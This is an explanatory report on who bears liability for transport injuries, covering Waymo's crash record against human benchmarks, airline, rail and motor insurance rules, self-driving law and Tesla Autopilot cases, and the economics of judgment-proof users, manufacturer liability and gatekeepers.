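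Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin difference is almost meaningless because it rests on two crashes, when human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same miles. The mix of cities does not distort the total. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes, compared with 64 actual crashes, a reduction of 67%.

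The San Francisco results are more puzzling, and they show how much the comparison depends on the benchmark. The table compares injury crashes per million miles in the two sets of figures.

| City | Waymo cars (Waymo) | Human benchmark (Waymo) | Reduction | Waymo cars (Teoh and colleagues) | Human benchmark (Teoh and colleagues) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |
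| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% |
| All cities studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

The two benchmarks' totals are almost identical, but their figures for individual cities differ. Of the three groups of human drivers, San Francisco's has the highest crash rate on Waymo's benchmark and the lowest on the other. Teoh and colleagues made no correction for unreported crashes, and they counted human crashes across the whole urban area, including Oakland and its surroundings, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the crowded city. Their benchmark therefore probably understates the crash rate of San Francisco's human drivers, and Waymo's may overstate it. The least favourable combination, Waymo's own higher crash rate against the lower human benchmark, still gives a reduction of about 47%.

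The study is independent, though not completely. It relied on mileage that Waymo chose to publish, and two of its three authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such comparisons. The two teams built their benchmarks differently and still found similar overall reductions, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to come only from its choice of method.

### Why 271 million miles say little about deaths

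The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate for 2025, 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, average driving over 271.3 million miles would kill about three people:

271.3 million × 1.10 ÷ 100 million ≈ 3.0

When three deaths are expected, one or five could easily occur by chance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would cover that distance with no deaths about 5% of the time, and with at most one death about 20% of the time. So even a record of no deaths would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a record of one death would not reach it.

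The national rate may not be the right benchmark either. It includes freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile, and it counts each death once however many vehicles were involved. Human drivers off the freeways were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in Teoh and colleagues' data, which would mean about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo counts about three serious injuries and deaths combined, so its vehicles were in at most about three fatal crashes. That is encouraging, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would do at least that well by luck about 15% of the time.

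Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to judge its death rate, and it does not report deaths separately. At the national rate, a billion miles of driving would result in 11 deaths, and a large difference would be much easier to detect. Until then, the argument that the cars save lives depends on the fall in serious injuries, which usually come from the same kinds of crash as deaths.

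### What changed besides the duty holder

Waymo replaced the human driver with software, used modern cars full of sensors and put a company in charge of them, all at the same time. Its record shows fewer crashes, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from having an operator.

The age of the cars seems to explain very little of the safety gap between Waymo and human drivers. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

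Empty cars explain somewhat more of the fall in injuries. Robotaxis often drive empty, and 31 of the 64 cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside when they crashed. Of the crashes with empty cars, 19% injured or may have injured someone, compared with 45% of those with passengers. This makes the fall in injuries look larger than the fall in crashes alone would justify. Empty cars cannot explain the 82% fall in crashes that set off an airbag, because Waymo says its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board.

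Waymo's cars may also have had easier driving. Nearly half of their crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with only 8% of human drivers' crashes. But 41% of Waymo's crashes were in the dark, compared with 27% for humans. Nobody can fully correct for these differences without knowing how many miles each group drove in those conditions.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the baseline. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that beating such drivers is a poor standard, and that crash counts leave out robotaxis that block emergency vehicles or pass stopped school buses. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe", but they defend the average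 as a measure of how people actually drive. The average is the right baseline for comparing operator-run and user-run systems, because a user-run system has to let in nearly everyone with a licence, including people who will misuse it.

Streetsblog also points out that robotaxis add traffic by driving around empty. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this understates its case. If the cars crash 68% less per mile, each mile of human driving would have to be replaced by more than three robotaxi miles before crashes increased.

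An operator can apply one policy to a whole fleet. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. It also requires every passenger to wear a seat belt, but five of the 33 occupied cars in the IIHS comparison had someone unbelted.

To measure the effect of the duty holder, researchers would need to compare company taxis with private cars when humans drive both. Waymo says that no public data on taxi or ride-hailing crashes and mileage would allow this across a wide range of outcomes. Comparing company-run driverless cars with privately run ones is no easier, because the automation widely on sale to private buyers still needs a driver who watches the road. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that such drivers lose attention or trust the system too much.

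Comparing one robotaxi company with another might show whether the quality of the operator matters. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless cars mainly in San Francisco until October 2023, when it withdrew them after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars, 38 of them in 2023. Companies must report such crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. The public record is therefore not enough to determine whether Cruise was safer or more dangerous than the drivers around it.

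## Who pays when someone is hurt?

Suppose two people each suffer an injury that costs them $600,000 in medical bills, lost earnings and other damages. A loose trolley struck one of them on a flight from Paris to New York, and a private car hit the other as he crossed a street in Los Angeles. The passenger will probably recover the whole sum from the airline, but the pedestrian might recover all of it or almost none, depending on what he can prove and who was driving.

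### An international flight

The passenger's claim falls under the *Montreal Convention 1999*, a treaty that governs airlines' liability on flights between the countries that have joined it. The airline is liable if an accident on board, or during boarding or disembarking, kills or physically injures a passenger. The claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. Courts generally take "accident" to mean an unexpected event external to the passenger, so a heart attack on an uneventful flight would not give rise to a claim.

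The treaty divides compensation into two tiers. The boundary between them has been 151,880 Special Drawing Rights (SDR) per passenger since 28 December 2024, according to *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) puts the new boundary at about $202,500.

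- Below the boundary, the airline must pay for proven losses even if it did nothing wrong.
- Above it, the airline must pay the rest unless it proves that neither it nor its staff were at fault, or that a third party was solely to blame.

So the airline owes the injured passenger the first $202,500 regardless. It can avoid the other $397,500 only by proving one of those two defences, which would be difficult if its own crew had failed to secure the trolley. If it succeeded, she would have to seek the rest from someone else, such as the trolley's manufacturer.

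Compensation can exceed the boundary. The standard ticket notice from IATA (2024) states that there are no financial limits for death or bodily injury. The first tier covers only actual losses, so a passenger with $10,000 of losses recovers $10,000.

The treaty has some disadvantages for passengers too. It rules out punitive damages, which courts in some countries award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. If the passenger's negligence contributed to her injury, a court can reduce the airline's liability, even in the first tier. She also loses her claim if she does not sue within two years. But she can often sue in the country where she lives, and the airline cannot use the terms of her ticket to reduce what it owes.

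A right to compensation is worth little if the airline cannot pay, so the treaty obliges governments to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, bar airlines from commercial service without it. *§ 205.5 Minimum coverage* sets the minimum at $300,000 per passenger, multiplied by 75% of the seats. For an aircraft with 180 seats, that comes to $40.5 million, or $225,000 per passenger if every seat is occupied. The policy must remain valid even if the airline goes bankrupt.

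These minimums are low, and large airlines usually buy much more cover. The American rule also requires only $20 million per large aircraft for people and property on the ground. *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) requires 300 million SDR, roughly $400 million, of such cover for an aircraft the size of a Boeing 737, plus at least 250,000 SDR per passenger.

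Air taxi operators in the United States need only $75,000 of insurance per passenger, a quarter of the airline minimum, although air taxis have many more fatal accidents per hour of flying than airlines.

### The common carrier's duty

The Montreal Convention does not cover American bus rides, train journeys or purely domestic flights. Passengers on these services normally have to prove negligence, but many states hold common carriers, businesses that offer transport to the public for payment, to a higher standard than other defendants. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 902. Duty of Common Carrier* (2025) tells jurors that carriers must use "the highest care and the vigilance of a very cautious person" but do not guarantee their passengers' safety.

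American courts applied this rule widely to 19th-century railways. The Transportation Research Board's *Liability* (2019) quotes an 1842 judgment that justified the rule by "the expediency of throwing the risk upon those who can best guard against it". Some courts went further and required the carrier to disprove negligence once a passenger had shown she was hurt on the journey.

New York abandoned the higher standard in a case about a bus seat. The plaintiff sat down on a seat that folded to make room for wheelchairs, and it collapsed under him. He could not show that the transit authority knew about the defect, so he argued that a proper inspection would have found it, citing a printout that recorded repairs to a "Lift Wheelchair" 11 days before the accident. The judge told the jury to apply the highest degree of care, and the jury found for the plaintiff.

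In *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998), New York's highest court ordered a new trial. Judge Levine identified two traditional reasons for holding carriers to a higher standard of care: early public transport was extremely dangerous, and passengers depended completely on the carrier. He concluded that ordinary negligence law could account for both, because reasonable care already means more care where the danger is greater. He also noted that public transport had become at least as safe as private travel.

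The change mattered in a later case about a loose strap on a bus. In *Boyd v Manhattan & Bronx Surface Tr. Operating Auth*, Judge Smith (2007) held that the passenger had to prove the company knew or should have known of the defect. Her burden of proof was therefore much like that of a pedestrian suing a motorist. Her one advantage was that her lawyers could examine the bus company's inspection and repair records, whereas most private motorists keep no comparable records.

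### The cap on rail claims

The US Code's *Title 49—Transportation* caps the total that all rail passengers can recover from all defendants after a single accident, including punitive damages. The cap was $200 million in 1997. In August 2026, the US Department of Transportation announced an increase from $322.9 million to $401.9 million to account for five years of inflation.

The cap makes no difference in most accidents. Reaching it would take about 670 passengers with losses of $600,000 each. But the losses from a death or permanent disability can be far higher than $600,000, so a crash with a few dozen deaths might exceed the cap. After a commuter train collision killed 25 people at Chatsworth, California, in 2008, a judge had to divide $200 million among victims whose losses totaled considerably more.

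Operators say the cap is needed to keep trains insurable. According to the Passenger Rail Advisory Committee's *Rail Passenger Liability Insurance and Indemnification Reform* (2026), insurers were restricting cover or leaving the market in the 1990s, and the cap kept premiums stable for nearly two decades. Its drafting subcommittee wants Congress to consider returning the cap to $200 million, or at least to stop raising it automatically. A return to $200 million would be a large loss for passengers, because inflation has roughly halved the value of that sum since 1997.

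The 2026 increase was expensive for railways that had to buy more insurance within 30 days. Smart Cities Dive reported initial extra costs of $790,000 for Caltrain in the San Francisco Bay Area and $600,000 for Metrolink in southern California. The head of a commuter railway coalition warned that a railway unable to find cover in time might have to stop running. The statute requires only Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to carry insurance, but commuter railways also buy high levels of cover, partly because the freight companies that own the tracks demand it.

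The cap applies only to claims by a railway's passengers. It does not limit the damages a driver hit at a level crossing can seek, although a court may find that the driver caused the collision. The accident figures show that most people killed by trains are not passengers, so the cap does not apply to most rail deaths.

### A pedestrian hit by a private car

The pedestrian in Los Angeles has to prove that the driver owed him a duty of care, that the driver breached it, that the breach caused his injury, and that he suffered losses. The duty is easy to prove, because every driver owes other road users reasonable care. Proving the breach may depend on witnesses who disagree about the traffic light.

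Breaking a traffic law makes the driver's fault easier to prove. In many states, courts treat the offence itself as negligence. The Transportation Research Board cites a 1920 New York case in which the court treated a failure to use lights as negligence, but still required proof that the lack of lights had caused the crash. A driver who faced a sudden emergency can argue that nobody could have reacted better.

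If the pedestrian crossed against the light, a California court would also reduce his damages in proportion to his share of the blame. In a few other states, even a small share can defeat a claim completely. The Montreal Convention likewise reduces an airline passenger's compensation to the extent that the passenger's own fault contributed to the injury.

Even a pedestrian who proves everything may be unable to collect the full amount. California requires private drivers to carry $30,000 of insurance for injuries to one person and $60,000 for everyone hurt in a crash. Many states require only $25,000 and $50,000. A minimum California policy would cover 5% of a pedestrian's $600,000 losses. The pedestrian could pursue the driver's savings and wages for the rest, but people who buy the minimum cover seldom have half a million dollars.

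The Insurance Research Council's *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists* estimates that 15.4% of American drivers were uninsured in 2023, about three percentage points more than in 2017. Another 18.0% were underinsured, an increase of about seven points. The council, which insurers support, calls drivers underinsured when they cause injuries that cost more than their policies will pay. Rising medical costs can therefore increase the underinsured rate even if no driver reduces their cover.

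The share of drivers who were uninsured ranged from 5.7% in Maine to 28.2% in Mississippi. The share who were underinsured ranged from 4.6% in the District of Columbia to 49.7% in Colorado. The District's low underinsured share does not mean that victims there are well protected, because its uninsured rate, 23.1%, was one of the highest in the country.

Drivers can buy uninsured motorist cover, which pays for injuries caused by hit-and-run drivers or drivers with no policy, and underinsured motorist cover, which adds to the payout when the other driver's policy is too small. If the pedestrian owns a car and bought this cover, it may pay him even though he was on foot, but he will have paid for protection against a stranger's failure to insure. In the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025), its president warned of a vicious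 circle in which more underinsured drivers push up premiums and higher premiums may lead more people to drive uninsured.

A federal study of American car accidents around 1970 and later research by RAND, a policy institute, found that people with minor injuries often recovered more than their financial losses, while people with the most serious injuries recovered only a fraction of theirs. The insurance rates do not show this difference. Low policy limits help to explain it, because they do not affect a $5,000 claim but cut off most of a $600,000 one.

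### Better cover for road victims

Injured people can receive adequate compensation even when individual drivers are responsible. The table compares the minimum insurance that different operators and drivers must carry for injuries to other people.

| Who must insure | Minimum cover for injuries |
|---|---|
| Airline, EU | 250,000 SDR (about $333,000) per passenger |
| Airline, US | $300,000 per passenger, for 75% of seats |
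| Air taxi firm, US | $75,000 per passenger, for 75% of seats |
| Freight truck company, US | $750,000 per crash |
| Driverless car company, California | $5 million |
| Private driver, California | $30,000 per person, $60,000 per crash |
| Private driver, EU | €1.3 million per person or €6.45 million per crash |
| Private driver, Britain | Unlimited |

A British motorist must have more insurance for each injured person than an American airline. In California, a driverless car company needs more than 80 times as much cover per crash as a private driver. The federal minimum for trucks has lost most of its value to inflation. Congress set it at $750,000 in 1980 and has not raised it since, according to Streetsblog USA's *This Doomsday Law Could Stop Trains Across America* (2026). That amount was worth about $3 million in today's money.

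Britain also has a fund for victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, the Motor Insurers' Bureau. Every motor insurer must belong to it and contribute, so insured motorists pay for it through their premiums. EU countries must have similar funds. If the pedestrian had been hurt in London, he would still have had to prove that the driver was at fault, but he could then have expected full compensation for his injuries even if the driver had no insurance.

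Other countries and states have reduced the need to prove fault. In about a dozen American states, a no-fault scheme pays an injured person's medical bills and some lost earnings regardless of who caused the crash. The payments are limited (to $50,000 under New York's basic cover), and people with serious injuries can usually still sue. In New Zealand, a public body has since 1974 paid for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings after any accidental injury, and injured people have given up the right to sue for compensation.

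No-fault schemes resemble the first tier of the Montreal Convention, since both pay without requiring proof of fault. But payments from New Zealand's scheme can fall well short of what a court would have awarded, particularly for pain and suffering. Careless drivers also pay little of the compensation themselves, so such schemes depend on traffic law and other penalties to discourage dangerous driving.

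### When software is driving

These rules assume that a person is driving each car. If software is driving, a victim may be unable to show that anyone in the vehicle was negligent. Perlo, Robey and colleagues argue in *Embodied AI* (2025) that governments need to clarify liability for AI-controlled machines in general, because people may disagree about whether the user or the maker should be responsible for a machine's decisions.

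Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car to drive itself if it meets a safety test. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", then answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or careless driving while the software is in control. The user must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy and take over when it gives a proper warning. Cars with nobody in charge on board, such as robotaxis, must have a licensed operator.

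An earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victim first if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The victim therefore does not have to find out whether a sensor, a software update or a mapping error caused the crash. In effect, Britain has kept the motorist's insurance policy and moved responsibility for the driving to a company.

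In June 2025, the government announced plans to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Until a car is authorised under the Act, the person behind the wheel remains responsible for driving it.

Driver assistance systems work on the same principle in the United States. Software may steer and brake, but the human must watch the road and take over when necessary. A manufacturer can still share the liability, as Tesla did after a crash in Florida in April 2019. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) that the driver of a Tesla Model S was using Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon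 Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The jury evidently thought the driver was mostly to blame, but few drivers could pay anything close to Tesla's share. More than 80% of the roughly $243 million total was punitive, so it is a poor guide to what a manufacturer would ordinarily owe for a third of the blame.

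Tesla has not overturned the verdict so far. The trial judge refused to set it aside in February 2026, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would leave Tesla owing roughly $172 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and that the trial court had ignored a limit in Florida law.

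Tesla has settled several similar cases before they reached a jury. One involved a Model S using Autopilot that hit a fire engine on a California motorway in February 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had allowed the family to argue that the name "Autopilot" and statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, misled customers about what the system could do. The settlement was reported in September 2026, but its terms are confidential, so other victims cannot use them to estimate what their own claims against a manufacturer might be worth.

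## Where should liability fall when users cannot pay or cannot be found?

Liability is meant to compensate victims, but it also gives people who expect to pay for the harm they cause a reason to avoid causing it. Economists judge accident law mainly by how well it gives people that reason. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that insurance would be a cheaper way to compensate victims if that were the only aim. He cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives.

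Economic analyses of liability usually aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions, rather than the number of accidents. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) gives the example of an accident that would cost 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if nobody takes care. Spending 3 on care cuts the chance to 10%, and spending 6 cuts it to 8%. The expected total cost is therefore 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best. Someone who must pay for all the harm faces the same totals and will choose moderate care without a regulator requiring it.

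A negligence rule also leads to moderate care, because people who take reasonable care owe nothing. But they don't pay for the accidents that happen despite their care, so they have too little reason to limit the activity. A careful driver who adds a thousand miles a year puts other people at slightly more risk and pays nothing for it. An airline that must compensate its injured passengers regardless of fault has a higher expected cost with each flight it adds.

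### Liability or regulation

The main alternative to liability is for a regulator to require precautions in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which method works better. The table applies them to an airline and a private driver.

| Factor | Liability works better when | Airline | Private driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The people who create the risk know more than the regulator | Both know a lot | The driver knows more about each trip |
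| Ability to pay | They can pay for the harm | Usually yes, with insurance | Often no |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find and sue them | Very high | High, except after a hit-and-run |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare and checking everyone is expensive | One inspection covers many flights | Checking every trip would cost far too much |

An airline is a good candidate for both liability and regulation. It has money to lose, and a regulator can inspect it at reasonable cost. The airline must also run a safety management system, which requires it to look for hazards the regulator might never notice.

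Neither liability nor regulation suits private drivers well. Only the driver knows how tired she is, which favours liability, but about a third of American drivers have no insurance or too little. Regulation doesn't depend on her ability to pay, but no regulator can watch her on every trip. Regulators do know more than most drivers about some general risks, such as how much a few drinks increase the chance of a crash.

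Countries use both regulation and liability for both kinds of transport. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains why a combination often works best. In his model, the regulator cannot see how much risk each person poses, so it sets one standard for everyone, based on the average. That standard requires too much care from people who pose little risk and too little from people who pose a lot. Liability can lead the riskier people to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability. If most people can't pay or don't expect a lawsuit, however, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

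### The judgment-proof problem

Someone is judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. This affects their behaviour before any accident, because a person with $30,000 would lose no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such people take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

His 1983 model combines this problem with the chance of escaping a lawsuit. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. A person who has assets of y, and who faces a lawsuit after an accident with probability q, minimises this instead:

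x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

The two calculations match only if a lawsuit is certain and the person can pay for all the harm. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss, and a $1,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution reduces expected harm by $5,000, so it is well worth buying. The table shows how much the precaution would save different users if they were liable regardless of fault.

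| User's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after an accident | Expected payment without the precaution | Saving from the precaution | Worth $1,000 to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 100% | $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| $50,000 | 100% | $500 | $250 | No |
| $1,000,000 | 5% | $500 | $250 | No |
| $400,000 | 40% | $1,600 | $800 | No |

The user with $50,000 skips the precaution, and so does a millionaire whom victims can identify only one time in twenty. In the last row, if the user only had limited assets or was only hard to identify, the precaution would still save them $2,000, enough to justify taking it. With both problems together, the saving is too small to justify it.

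A negligence rule gives users somewhat more reason to take the precaution, because those who take it escape liability entirely. If a lawsuit is certain, a user who is liable regardless of fault needs $200,000 in assets before the precaution is worth buying. Under a negligence rule, $100,000 is enough, though the user with $50,000 would still skip the precaution.

That user also has too little reason to give up the activity. Even with the precaution, the activity costs society $6,000 ($1,000 for the precaution and $5,000 in remaining expected harm), but she will go ahead if it is worth more than $500 to her.

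The example probably exaggerates how careless drivers are, because a driver who crashes may be hurt as well as sued. It fits better when the danger falls entirely on other people. Companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. A small air taxi firm could likewise cause far more harm than it could pay for.

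### Insurance, higher damages and taxes

Judgment-proof people have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. In the running example, full cover would cost the user with $50,000 about $10,000, but her expected loss without it is only $500.

Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers, but its effect on safety depends on what the insurer can check. If the insurer can check that the user has taken the precaution, it can cut her premium from $10,000 to $5,000, and she will take it. If the insurer can't check, the precaution saves her nothing, so she has even less reason to take it than she would without insurance, when it would save her $250. A car insurer can easily find out what car someone drives and whether she has had accidents, but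 it has a harder time finding out how often she looks at her phone.

Courts could raise damages to make up for the injurers who escape. If victims sue only one injurer in twenty, damages of twenty times the harm would in theory restore the right incentive. In the example, that means a judgment of $20 million, which might influence a large company but would make no difference to someone with $50,000.

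A tax equal to the expected harm is easier to collect than damages, because a person who cannot pay $1,000,000 in damages may be able to pay a $10,000 tax. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) concludes that governments should still use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for injurers who escape lawsuits. To set the tax, the state would have to estimate the expected harm, whereas a court only has to measure harm that has already happened. Prison can also deter people with no money, but it is expensive.

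Governments could also exclude people who have too few assets. This would keep out some people who could afford the expected cost of the harm but not the full cost of an accident. For private driving, it would ban most motorists who aren't rich or well insured.

### Making the manufacturer pay the rest

Another option is to make a wealthier company share the liability. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines when a manufacturer should pay for harm that its customers do to other people, such as hitting a pedestrian with a car or committing murder with a gun. Courts have traditionally refused to hold manufacturers liable when the product worked as designed.

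In their model, many manufacturers compete to sell a dangerous product. Each chooses how much to spend on safety features, which buyers can see before they choose. Buyers then decide how much to buy and how carefully to use it. Safety features and careful use both reduce the chance of an accident. Manufacturers can pay any damages, but users may not be able to. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost of making the product plus any damages the manufacturer expects to pay.

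If users can pay for all the harm, the best rule is to make only them liable. They take the right amount of care because carelessness costs them money. They are also willing to pay more for a safer product, which gives manufacturers a reason to make one. They buy the right amount because the price plus their expected liability equals the product's full cost to society. This result assumes that buyers understand the risks.

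If users are alike and cannot pay in full, holding only users liable leads to careless use, poor safety features and too many sales. The best rule in the model is then residual manufacturer liability, under which the user pays as much as she can and the manufacturer pays the rest. After a $1,000,000 accident, a user with $50,000 would pay the full $50,000 and the manufacturer would pay the remaining $950,000.

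Suppose the manufacturer can build the $1,000 precaution from the earlier example into the product. Under user-only liability, the precaution would add $1,000 to the price and save the buyer only $250, so manufacturers would leave it out. Under residual liability, the manufacturer would expect to pay $9,500 in damages per sale without the precaution, but only $5,750 for the precaution and the remaining damages with it. A manufacturer that left it out would have to charge more for a more dangerous product, and would lose its customers.

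The rule can't make users as careful as they should be, because they still have only $50,000 to lose. But it makes them pay first, which gives them more reason to be careful than if the manufacturer paid for everything. Manufacturers can't build every precaution into a product, so roads would still need laws against drunk and reckless driving.

Hay and Spier say in a footnote that their results would be similar if users had plenty of money but were unlikely to be held responsible. The case for residual liability therefore also covers users who cannot be found.

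The other footnote compares manufacturers with employers, who are liable for their employees' negligence. An employer can supervise and dismiss its staff, but a manufacturer usually can't control how customers use a product after the sale. The same is true of the developer of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Liability can therefore lead an airline to train its pilots better, maintain its aircraft or cancel a flight in bad weather, while a carmaker can respond mainly by changing its cars' design or price.

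### When higher prices drive away safe users

The case for residual liability becomes weaker when some users are more dangerous than others. Manufacturers in the model cannot tell dangerous buyers from safe ones, so they have to charge both the same price. If residual liability raises that price, it matters whether the safe or the dangerous buyers stop buying first.

Hay and Spier illustrate this with a product that costs $10 to make. Of every 100 people, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99. The other person values it at $310.01 and causes $300 of harm, none of which she can pay for. Nobody can change the risk by taking more care or improving the product.

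Under user-only liability, the price is $10 and everyone buys. Under residual liability, the manufacturer would have to spread the $300 of damages over 100 buyers and charge $13. The product is worth only $12.99 to the safe users, so they would all stop buying. The manufacturer would then have to charge the one dangerous user $310, which she would still be willing to pay. The table shows the results per 100 people.

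| | User-only liability | Residual manufacturer liability |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $310 |
| Safe buyers | 99 | 0 |
| Harmful buyers | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to others | $300 | $300 |
| Victims' compensation | $0 | $300 |
| Benefit to society after all costs | $296.02 | $0.01 |

Residual liability eliminates almost all the benefit of the product without preventing any harm. It compensates the victim, but that doesn't change the total, because a $300 loss counts the same whoever bears it. Someone who cares strongly about compensation might not accept that user-only liability is better here.

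The example shows a possible outcome, not necessarily a common one. If the safe users valued the product at $13.01, they would keep buying it at $13, and the two rules would produce the same total benefit. If the harmful user valued it at only $200, residual liability would end the market. This would prevent the $300 of harm, but user-only liability would still be better for society by about $186, because the safe users' benefits outweigh the net loss from the harmful user.

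In this version of the model, residual liability always does better than user-only liability if harmful users are more likely than safe users to stop buying when the price rises. If safe users are more likely to stop, either rule may be better. User-only liability becomes more attractive as the difference in harm between the two groups grows. Hay and Spier do not measure these differences in any real market, so the model alone does not show which rule would be better for cars.

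Differences in wealth create another problem for residual liability. The price of an ordinary product includes the damages that manufacturers expect to pay for poor customers. A rich customer who bought it would pay this higher price and also pay for her own accidents. Manufacturers therefore sell rich customers a separate version with more safety features than are worth their cost. Poor customers don't want that version, because they have little to gain from avoiding liability. Residual liability is worthwhile if enough users can't pay, but user-only liability is better if most can.

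### The cheapest cost avoider

More than one company may have supplied the means of causing harm. Hay and Spier mention the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people with a bomb he made from fertiliser and diesel fuel and carried in a rented truck. They ask whether the fertiliser manufacturer, fuel company and truck rental firm should all have been liable, and leave the question open.

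The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In an ordinary negligence case, a court may ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes that the court ask instead who was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it. That party then pays for the accident and decides which precautions are worthwhile. The 1842 judgment on the duties of carriers rested on a similar argument.

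On a flight, the cheapest cost avoider is nearly always the airline or the aircraft's manufacturer, because passengers can do little to prevent an accident. On the road, it depends on the cause of the crash. A carmaker can fix a weak brake design far more cheaply than thousands of owners could, but drivers can easily prevent drunk-driving crashes by staying sober.

The party that could prevent a harm most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider, may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages. A drunk driver with no savings could have prevented the crash more cheaply than anyone else, but the threat of a lawsuit may not have influenced him. The carmaker can pay, but if it were liable, it might have to fit an alcohol lock to every car, including those of people who never drink. A court or legislature then has to choose between the party that can prevent the harm cheaply and the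 one that will respond to liability.

### Gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent someone else's misconduct by refusing to help. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise third parties who fail to do so, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists his four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and practical penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
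- The gatekeeper does not already have enough private reason to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer might go.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

An airline meets the last two conditions well when one of its pilots is unfit to fly. It already monitors its pilots, and a pilot it grounds can't take the passengers up in another aircraft. A car dealer is a much weaker gatekeeper, because it may meet a buyer only once and anyone it turns away can buy a used car from a stranger. A rental firm can refuse customers who have no licence, but they may be able to borrow a car from a friend.

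Kraakman divided gatekeepers into whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing; bouncers, who turn people away; and chaperones, who supervise a client over time. The airline is a chaperone to its pilots, while the rental firm is at most a bouncer. A chaperone can prevent more kinds of harm, but only if it has a continuing relationship with the person it supervises.

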